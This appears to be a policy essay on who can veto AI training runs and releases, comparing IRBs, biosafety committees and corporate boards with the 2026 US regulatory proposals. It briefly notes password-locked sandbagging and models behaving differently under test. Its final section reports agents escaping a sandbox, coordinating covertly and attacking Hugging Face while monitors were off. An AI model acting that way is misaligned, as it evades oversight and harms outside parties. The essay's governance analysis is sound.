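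Academic conferences have a similar power, but they use it much later. In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organizers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The organizers then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021). The rejections were binding, but the authors had already done the research and could publish it elsewhere.

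Researchers asked to write about risks may miss the important ones. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funder that asked nanoscientists to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt out of their depth. Stanford's applicants also struggled and asked for more examples, which the instructions now include.

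### Boards inside companies

In 2013, a year before Facebook published its experiment on users' emotions, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" for companies that studied their customers. Each company would form a small committee of people with varied training to check planned studies against principles set in advance. In return, a company with a rigorous and open board might receive some protection from the Federal Trade Commission.

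Calo called this a thought experiment, and only part of it came about. In October 2014, after the outcry over its experiment, Facebook set up an internal panel to review sensitive research. In 2015 the Obama administration drafted a privacy bill that provided for review boards approved by the Commission, but Congress did not pass it. Companies remained free to decide whether to create boards and how much power to give them.

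Microsoft Research started an ethics review programme in 2013. It works as an IRB but interprets "human subjects" broadly enough to include risks to society, so it reviews many projects that a university board would consider outside its remit. Bernstein and colleagues took it as a model and described its approach as anthropological because it looks at communities as well as individuals. Where the Common Rule applies to a study, Microsoft's executives cannot override the board, just as a dean cannot override a university's board. For the company's privately funded research, the board's power comes from company policy, which executives can change.

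The programme reviews research rather than products. Microsoft also created a committee called Aether to advise its senior leaders on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, one of its founders, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an institutional review committee that considered research projects, papers and collaborations. In 2022 the company said the committee met every two weeks and included researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff. They judged projects against DeepMind's own operating principles. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology and biosecurity. Committee members could recommend changing or slowing a project, but DeepMind does not seem to have published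 any rule stopping its executives from ignoring their advice. A separate committee reviews DeepMind's experiments with human participants.

### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could not stop a product, and Google did not have to submit any particular kind of project to it.

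Google employees immediately objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

The council collapsed because people disagreed about who should sit on it, not because it lacked power. They would probably have fought harder over a council with a veto. Google had picked the members itself, without a public process that its critics might have accepted as fair.

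Google could have abolished a council with a veto just as quickly. A university can close its IRB too, but it then has to find another board or stop its covered research, because the law still requires approval. Google needed nobody's approval for its products after it dissolved the council. A promise to obey a board therefore does little to bind a company that can dissolve the board when they disagree.

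### Algorithm review boards

In 2021, Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that any company using AI needs its own IRB. The board would review projects before development began and could approve them, require changes or veto them.

Some companies had such boards within a few years, though they may not have got the idea from Blackman. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked in organizations with a board or committee that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead.

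| Sector | Boards | Boards with power to decide | What the boards reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | 2 | Every model, with closer review of riskier ones |
| Health | 4 | 3 | Everything at two, documents at one, and projects on request at the one without power |
| Technology | 1 | None | Documents |
| Government | 1 | None | Projects selected by risk |

The two finance boards consisted of officers who managed the risk of faulty models. The health boards included clinicians, statisticians, lawyers, and experts in privacy and ethics. One person in finance said that low-risk models got approval almost instantly and complex ones within a month, but at one health organization, a tool that used patients' electronic records could take more than a year to pass all its checkpoints.

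Hadley and colleagues asked what such boards need to be effective. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that a board should be part of the controls an organization already has, such as those for legal or financial risk. Six mentioned support from senior leaders, and one said that employees care about what their boss cares about. Six mentioned developers who were open to review, and six mentioned an existing habit of following regulations. The finance and health organizations already had that habit, which may explain why their boards had more power than the one in the technology company.

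Thirteen people mentioned money, the most common obstacle. Seven said their organizations saw review as a cost because it slowed development. Like IRBs, the boards had trouble proving their worth. They tended to count the tools they had reviewed, and one person in finance took the absence of public failures as a sign of success. None could say what number would be good performance.

Nobody in the study thought an ordinary IRB was enough. Interviewees pointed out that data projects are often exempt from IRB review and that IRBs are not designed to monitor a system for years after its launch. At one health organization, a project needed approval from both an IRB and an ethics board.

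Hadley and colleagues conclude that algorithm review boards are among the more effective ways for organizations to govern their own AI. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish this, especially since the researchers looked for people likely to be involved in such work. They did find that some companies will give a committee a real veto. But obeying a veto may force a frontier developer to abandon its main product, whereas a bank that rejects a faulty lending model can build another.

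### Biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees, like IRBs, are local committees that can stop research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, fearing that a new organism might escape and spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines that put such work under these committees. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) counted 1,362 of them.

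Like IRBs, these committees get their authority largely from federal money. Any institution that receives NIH funds for research on recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the agency's guidelines, according to UCCS's *Guide to NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant and Synthetic Nucleic Acid*. A committee has at least five members, at least two of whom must come from outside the institution. These two represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, according to a University of Miami self-assessment form. An IRB needs only one outside member, who has no such duty.

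The two kinds of committee also protect different people. A gene therapy trial needs approval from both an IRB, which is mainly concerned with the patient, and a biosafety committee, which asks whether the modified virus could infect a nurse, a relative or a stranger.

The committee judges that danger by how easily the organism spreads, what dose causes disease, how long it survives outside the laboratory, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups, and the committee checks that the laboratory's containment matches the danger. Containment ranges from ordinary benches to sealed rooms with their own air supply. The guidelines also set out which experiments need approval and from whom. Jordan proposed a similar scale for AI.

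| Review required in biology | Example in biology | Jordan's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the committee and the NIH director | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need against it | Local and federal review of the riskiest systems, or of any that people cannot reliably switch off |
| Approval by the committee, with NIH deciding the containment | Copying genes for extremely potent toxins | Local review with federal advice for a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
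| Approval by the committee before the start | Testing some modified microbes on live animals | Local approval for early tests of moderately risky systems |
| Notice to the committee at the start | Creating modified rodents that need only basic containment | Notice before taking apart an existing low-risk system to see how it works |
| None | Buying modified rodents | None for buying a commercial AI system to study it |

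Middle Tennessee State University (2026) still lists the first two kinds of experiment as needing approval from both NIH and the local committee before they begin.

### Jordan's committee for AI

Jordan thought biosafety committees might be the best model for AI because they were designed for a science whose dangers were poorly understood. Local committees could pass the riskiest projects up to a federal one. Clear categories would also reduce the inconsistency IRBs are notorious for, because reviewers would have less room to disagree about how much scrutiny a project needs.

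Each AI committee would have at least seven members, including experts in AI and one person from outside the institution. Biosafety committees have two outside members, so having only one is odd for a body meant to protect the public. Jordan also wanted a member to represent the interests of AI systems as they became more capable, much as veterinarians do for animals on animal research committees.

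The proposed risk groups show how hard it is to write good categories. The groups depend mainly on how far a system might interfere with people's abilities, welfare and sense of self. Group 4 includes a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control. Group 2 includes autocorrect, because it may make people worse at spelling and grammar, and early tests of group 2 systems would need the committee's approval. A university that followed this scheme closely would soon overreach into harmless research, as IRBs have.

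Biologists can also usually assign an organism to a risk group before an experiment because they know how it or its relatives behave, whereas an AI developer has to guess what a new model will be able to do before training it. Containment suits a laboratory that never intends to release its microbes, but most developers train a model in order to release it. Biosafety committees are therefore a closer analogy for reviewing a training run, when the developer can keep the system isolated, than for reviewing the decision to release it.

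Jordan acknowledged that the federal committee would need authority from Congress, but Congress has not created it. NIH had just cut back the national committee that held public hearings on troubling gene research, turning it into a forum for broader discussion in April 2019. The idea of graded risk levels did spread, and in 2023 the AI developer Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels". These were loosely modelled on the containment levels used in biology and called for stricter precautions as Anthropic's models became more dangerous. Anthropic did not include outside committee members, and it decided for itself which level each model had reached.

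## Designs for approving a training run before it starts

Some designs for AI regulation would require approval before a training run starts, as an IRB requires approval before a study starts. The most detailed is *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on how a US agency could approve a large training run, monitor it, and then decide whether the developer may release the model. *Certified Safe* calls this hypothetical agency the Federal AI Administration and, for concreteness, places it in the Department of Energy.

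These designs resemble IRB review, but they borrow from other regulators. *Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new types of aircraft, and some from the FDA's approval of drugs. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, uses nuclear power, rocket launches and high-risk biology as models. The 2026 US proposals described below do not use the IRB as their model either. Reid Blackman named the IRB when he proposed review boards for companies that use AI, but those boards would get their power from the company rather than from the law.

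### One run, from application to release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to spend 100 days training a model with 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Certified Safe* proposes reviewing runs planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold it takes from a 2023 executive order. Larkfield would first discuss its plans informally with the agency and report how much computation it intends to use. This step serves the same purpose as a university's check on whether a study needs review. The agency could apply the threshold flexibly and require review of a smaller run with an unusual design.

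The agency then sets up a certification board for the run. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, the senior officials assigned to the project, and any consultants the board asks for. The board can accept or reject Larkfield's documents at every gate, up to the final decision on release. It is more independent than a university's IRB, but reserves no seat for a layperson.

Larkfield next submits a Training Authorization Application, the counterpart of a protocol. The application describes the model's design, training data and planned uses. It gives a timetable and the exact number of operations, and describes the safety measures and the security of every data centre involved. It also contains forecasts, which have no close equivalent in a protocol. Larkfield must predict the model's scores on particular tests at several checkpoints, give a range for each prediction, and explain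 its reasoning.

Say Larkfield predicts that the model will complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks on day 30, 35% on day 60 and 45% on day 100, give or take five percentage points. The board examines the argument for these numbers and will probably reject the application if it can't confirm that they are reasonable. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization and the run can start. The forecasts also determine which precautions Larkfield must take, so the company has a reason to be accurate. If its forecasts are too high, it will pay for security it doesn't need, and if they are too low, the board may later stop the run.

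On day 30, the checkpoint completes 38% of the tasks. Larkfield has to revise its forecasts and now expects 75% by the end. The design does not require Larkfield to explain why the model improved so fast, which it may be unable to do, but Larkfield must show either that its new forecasts hold up or that the new abilities are no cause for serious concern. The board can demand stronger precautions. It can also pause the run if it would probably have refused approval had it seen these forecasts at the outset. Suppose the board pauses the run and lets Larkfield resume two weeks later in a more secure data centre.

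While the model trains, the agency and Larkfield also agree on the requirements the finished model must meet. These can be as precise as the FAA's, which require an airliner's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also sets extra conditions for unusual aircraft, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if Larkfield's model turned out to be able to browse the internet unaided, the agency might require it to obey the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access.

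After training, Larkfield runs the agreed tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests, and may add its own. It could keep the sample secret so that Larkfield can't prepare for it. If the model fails a requirement, Larkfield can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or propose a more limited use to which the requirement doesn't apply. The final approval lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. Inspections, incident reports and periodic tests continue after release, and the agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

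### Where the two procedures match

| Step | IRB and the heart drug trial | *Certified Safe* and Larkfield's run |
|---|---|---|
| Does review apply? | Someone checks the definitions and exemptions | The agency compares planned computation with a threshold |
| Protocol | Procedures, risks and consent | Design, forecasts, safeguards and security |
| Amendment | The board approves changes first, except in an emergency | Larkfield revises failed forecasts, and repeats many tests if it changes the finished model |
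| Continuing review | At least once a year | Tests at frequent checkpoints, with inspections |
| Suspension | Investigators break the board's conditions, or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm | The model is, or will soon be, much more capable than the board expected |
| Permission to sell | The FDA decides | The same agency and board decide |

A yearly review would be useless for a run that lasts 100 days, so the checkpoints must replace it. They also let Larkfield's board act sooner than an IRB. The board can stop the run because of a test score, whereas an IRB often learns of a danger because a patient has been harmed.

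The IRB requirement that fits training runs least well is prior approval of amendments. Engineers may adjust the mix of training data or restart from an earlier checkpoint many times during a run, and a board that had to approve each change would halt the work. A sensible rule would require approval only for listed changes, such as using far more computation or adding data on dangerous pathogens, and leave the rest to the engineers. It would also need a version of the IRB's emergency exception, so that nobody has to wait for permission to shut down a run that looks dangerous.

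In medicine, an IRB decides whether the heart drug trial may begin, and the FDA later decides whether the company may sell the drug. *Certified Safe* gives both decisions to one agency. Its board would know the model well by the time Larkfield applied to release it. But a board that had let a company spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run might find it awkward to refuse the release.

### What the reviewer can know in advance

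Before the run, the board can inspect the data centre, read the testing plan, and find out who will have access to the weights. It can also look at how Larkfield's earlier models behaved, but it has to rely on forecasts of the new model's abilities.

Many of those forecasts come from scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs. They relate the amount of computation and data to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A developer can train several small models, plot their losses, and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

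But loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to break into a computer. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will break in about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it will break in about 60% of the time. A modest and predictable improvement in each step can therefore turn a mostly harmless model into a dangerous one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its forecasting methods may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored, but a board that tests only at intervals could be surprised either way.

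The board can test a checkpoint of the partly trained model. The testers should train it a little further and try different prompts, because it may fail a task that it could do with a little help. *Certified Safe* suggests running tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often. Testing a checkpoint still cannot establish what the model will be able to do after later training, or once someone has built better software around it. A dishonest developer could also disguise a model's abilities before handing it over. Researchers have shown that a model can be made to perform badly unless the user supplies a password.

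Before training starts, the board can thus judge Larkfield's preparations much better than it can judge the model. Its first approval has to be provisional, and it will learn at the checkpoints whether it was right to approve the run.

### Safety cases and Belfield's path to pre-approval

*Certified Safe* starts with a full approval system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests reaching one in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps with comments from outside assessors. Eventually they might need the regulator's approval, and a run should not go ahead unless the regulator could be assured that the risks were low enough.

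At the second stage, the developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear plant operators already have to produce them. *Certified Safe* also proposes safety cases, but for the finished model, when a requirement is too abstract to check with a single test.

One common format, Goal Structuring Notation, sets out the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, the narrower claims that support it are below, and the evidence is at the bottom. Engineers have used it for aircraft, submarines and railways. Larkfield's main claim might be that its model will not cause serious harm during training. It could support this with three narrower claims:

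- The model will not be capable of a serious cyberattack before day 60. The evidence is the forecasts and tests of earlier models.
- If it becomes capable sooner, it will have no connection to outside networks. The evidence is an inspection of the data centre.
- Nobody will be able to steal the weights. The evidence is the result of attempts by hired hackers.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and ask whether the three together are enough. In the example, the first claim failed on day 30, but the other two could still have prevented harm. If three safeguards each had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail in one run in a thousand. If the same stolen password could defeat two of them, all three might fail in one run in a hundred. Reviewers should therefore look closely for shared weaknesses, which are easy to miss when different specialists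 write each part.

A safety case differs from a protocol mainly in that the developer has to argue that the risks are reasonable, rather than leaving the board to find that they are. This makes the reviewer's job clearer, but a well-written argument can also lead reviewers to consider only the dangers the developer thought of. For a training run, the developer should state in the safety case which checkpoint results would prove the argument wrong and what it would do in response.

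Belfield's gradual approach would let officials read some risk assessments before they had to approve or refuse any runs. But until the last stage, the government could know about a dangerous run and have no power under the scheme to refuse it. Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little to a developer's work, since developers already plan such runs carefully. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for approval could burden developers much more.

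To enforce the rules, Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced AI chips depend on compliance. IRBs gained their power in a similar way, when the government made review a condition of research grants, but frontier developers need chips more than they need grants. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with undeclared training. The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous data centres, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

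### When a veto over testing and release can work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation suits AI. They define it as a rule that a firm must test its product before taking a further step, combined with a regulator who uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A firm follows the regulator's testing rules closely because it needs approval, and the regulator can decide better because the firm has done the tests. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the FDA because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve.

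An IRB has the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition, but not most of the testing. It relies largely on a written plan and on earlier studies by others. A board for AI runs would be in the same position on the first day of a run, and would come closer to the definition at each checkpoint.

They argue that the FDA's system works because of conditions that AI may not yet meet. One is that the regulator can tell what it is regulating. A drug is a particular molecule, and thousands of patients can take the same one. A developer can alter a model with further training, and customers can give it new abilities by building software around it, so it is hard to say when it has changed enough to need new approval. A fixed computation threshold also lets through more capable models over time. *Certified Safe* notes that a model released in late 2023 with 7 billion weights outscored the best model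 of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a widely used test.

The regulator must also be able to measure the risks. Doctors know much about how drugs damage the liver, and a trial can show how often a particular drug does so. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, official stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also learn to behave well in tests and differently in use.

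The regulator must also be able to observe what firms do. Even the FDA struggles with this after it has approved a drug. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers.

Finally, someone has to enforce the rules. Large runs are hard to hide because they use so much equipment and electricity, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. *Certified Safe* says regulators could probably detect unauthorized training. It treats unauthorized use as a much greater concern, since a company could secretly copy the model from an approved run for its own engineers to use. The paper recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices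 to cheat emissions tests. Regulators found out when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

The FAA's record is less reassuring than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper cites a figure of only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. As the paper reports, Boeing had persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from one requirement, and Boeing later paid more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. Aircraft are also far better understood than AI models.

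Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. In 1906, Congress gave the federal government power to remove bad drugs from the market but not to approve drugs before they were sold. Approval came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory in 1962, by which time the science of clinical trials had improved. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society may not recover from the worst accidents well enough to learn from them.

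The comparison with drugs also strengthens the case for reviewing the training itself. A failed drug can sit on a company's shelf without endangering anyone, but someone who steals a model's weights can use the model even if the developer never releases it.

### Who could block a run under the 2026 US proposals

Two AI developers and an advocacy group published plans for federal regulation in the summer of 2026. None of the plans would require developers to get permission before training begins, but they differ in what the government could stop later.

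| Proposal | During training | At public release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No power to block | Compulsory evaluation, but no power to block | Penalties for breaking reporting and safety rules, and liability for severe harm |
| Anthropic | No approval gate | Possible ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation | Possible limits on use in extreme cases |
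| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Emergency order can halt development or internal use | Emergency order can halt release | Emergency order can withdraw the model |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

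Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's plan, concludes that "mandatory" evaluation under the plan comes close to "advisory", since no one has to follow the resulting advice. Zurich's ethics committee was in much the same position when it reviewed the Reddit experiment, although OpenAI's plan would at least make the objections public before release. Khan thinks public, non-binding advice could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo.

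CAISI also differs from an IRB in that a developer can release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, whereas a study cannot start until an IRB approves it. The rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A drug trial can similarly go ahead if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but the FDA can order a longer wait and an IRB must still approve the trial. Khan instead suggests giving CAISI a limited extension, which would help an overworked evaluator finish, but the developer could still ignore the result.

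Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and offers a range of options. A government agency would review the developer's published risk reports and an independent evaluator's findings. It could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the reports showed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

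Khan describes Anthropic's framework, together with an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a plan for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail tests. The framework itself lists more cautious options. Most of the violations it describes concern reports that a developer publishes when it releases a model or every six months, so the agency might learn of a dangerous model only once people were using it. One option would also stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The evaluator's opinion would then matter a great deal, and developers would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognizes this danger, which is the same as board shopping, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the better ones to developers.

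Of the three plans, only ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* includes an explicit power to stop training. The government would set minimum safety standards, and its examiners would continually check the largest developers, much as the Federal Reserve supervises big banks. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

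This is closer to an IRB's power to suspend a study than to its power to refuse one, because the developer may start without permission and the government must give a good reason to stop it. The government would rarely have enough evidence before training, but Larkfield's surprising score on day 30 might be enough. ARI adds a second safeguard that could matter more often. Each developer would have to specify in its own safety plan when it must stop, and if the developer and the government disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, work should halt until they resolved the disagreement.

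Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have also drafted a bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act. It would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An audit can reveal that a developer has broken its promises, but it can't block a training run unless the law also lets someone act on the findings.

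### Legal challenges to an approval rule

A developer that lost a decision would probably go to court, where it might argue that the agency had exceeded its powers or acted without good reason. Congress could answer much of the objection about powers by stating clearly which runs need approval and on what grounds the agency may refuse. The charge of acting without good reason is harder to avoid because the field changes so quickly. Khan notes that agencies generally have to publish binding rules in draft, consider comments, and justify each change. *Certified Safe* would let the agency add conditions while a model was still training. Larkfield could complain that it had spent most of its money before it learned what the agency wanted, or that a rival had faced easier conditions. Anthropic's options include treating models with similar capabilities equally and allowing a fast appeal to a judge,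 which would reduce that risk.

The developer might also invoke the First Amendment. Philip Hamburger objects to IRBs on the ground that the government may not require a licence before people speak, and the same objection could apply to some AI rules. It seems weakest against a requirement for approval before training, since running chips in a data centre looks more like operating a factory than publishing a book. It is stronger against a ban on publishing a model's weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the government's export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. It is harder to argue that weights are speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code.

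The reasons for refusing a training run would also affect how easily the rule could be defended. A requirement to secure a data centre against thieves does not concern what the model writes. *Certified Safe* would also allow requirements on bias and misinformation, and a developer could argue that these let officials decide which opinions a model may express. The rule would be easier to defend without those requirements.

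If judges did treat approval as a licence to speak, the features that make an IRB's veto strong would make a similar veto over training runs harder to defend in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must carry the burden of proof and either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. An IRB has no deadline, and the researcher has to satisfy it on every point. ARI's 72-hour limit fits the court's requirements much better, but it would give the government only three days to assemble evidence about a model that its own developer may not understand.

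## Who can stop a training run or a release today

Approval systems that would require permission before a training run are still proposals. Other kinds of reviewers already exist. One test of their power, taken from section 46.112, is whether the person in charge can approve what the reviewer has rejected. At the frontier developers, that person usually can. The clearest exception is a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a release.

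### OpenAI's advisers and the committee above them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. If a model's ability is "High" in any of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it is "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

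A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the tests and safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

OpenAI also states that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", because the company's leadership may decide without it. An IRB blocks a study if it doesn't act, but OpenAI's chief executive can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group never meets, so the group is only advisory.

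The framework also mainly covers deployment. OpenAI applies it to a checkpoint during training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework does not require the group's consent before a run begins.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. At the time, this was only the company's own arrangement. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a nonprofit-controlled public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for a list of commitments.

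Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, describes those commitments. The nonprofit's committee can require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee seems to pass the test for releases, since the chief executive has no evident right to go ahead after it refuses. It is also harder to abolish than Google's external council was, because OpenAI would have to break its commitments to two states.

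The committee has used its power, at least mildly. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back, which is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen if it did. OpenAI has disclosed little about when or why the delays occurred, so outsiders can't judge whether they made any model safer.

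The committee's independence is limited too. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. That right may cover training as well as releases, because the commitments mention the safety of "model development", but outsiders cannot confirm this.

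### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California law and a European Union code. Its threshold for a severe disaster is lower than the older framework's, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But it doesn't change who decides. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers readers to the older framework's appendix, which gives the chief executive the final say.

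Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new document a watered-down version of the old one, partly because it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI presents the two as complementary and says it will keep using both. The critics still have a point, because the new document is the framework OpenAI publishes under state law, which California can penalize it for breaking, and the promise to stop is in the old one.

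The staff who supply the Safety Advisory Group with evidence may also have changed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Either way, the group relies on evidence from employees of the company whose models it judges.

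### The August 2026 pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which involved over 17,000 actions in a weekend.

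OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test. In May they noticed agents communicating but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the testing. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI realized its own models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

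OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that right after the incident the company paused the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and let other jobs resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

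The two main reasons the company gave were the attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a judgment it made on 7 August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that no single event had been decisive. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Altman's explanation that models were improving faster than researchers expected and that several findings showed varying degrees of misalignment. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that OpenAI already had tools for detecting what the models intended but had not used them on this test because it had underestimated the system.

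OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision. It did not name the person who ordered the pause, or attribute the order to the board committee, a regulator or an outside evaluator. The committee was due to oversee the investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. This seems to conflict with the framework, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI now treated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but had not updated the framework to state which safeguards such a model required. The company could reply that it had specified them in its August announcement, in which it called for stronger isolation of untrusted code, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring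 whenever Astra used tools.

Even so, OpenAI wrote those standards while its own run was on hold pending them, and then decided that it had met them. A cardiologist whose trial is suspended may also propose new safeguards, but the IRB decides whether they are enough.

The episode is evidence that a frontier developer can stop itself, even under competition. OpenAI reported that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it accepted them while competitors kept working. But the pause came after the attack, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone outside the company could have ordered it sooner.

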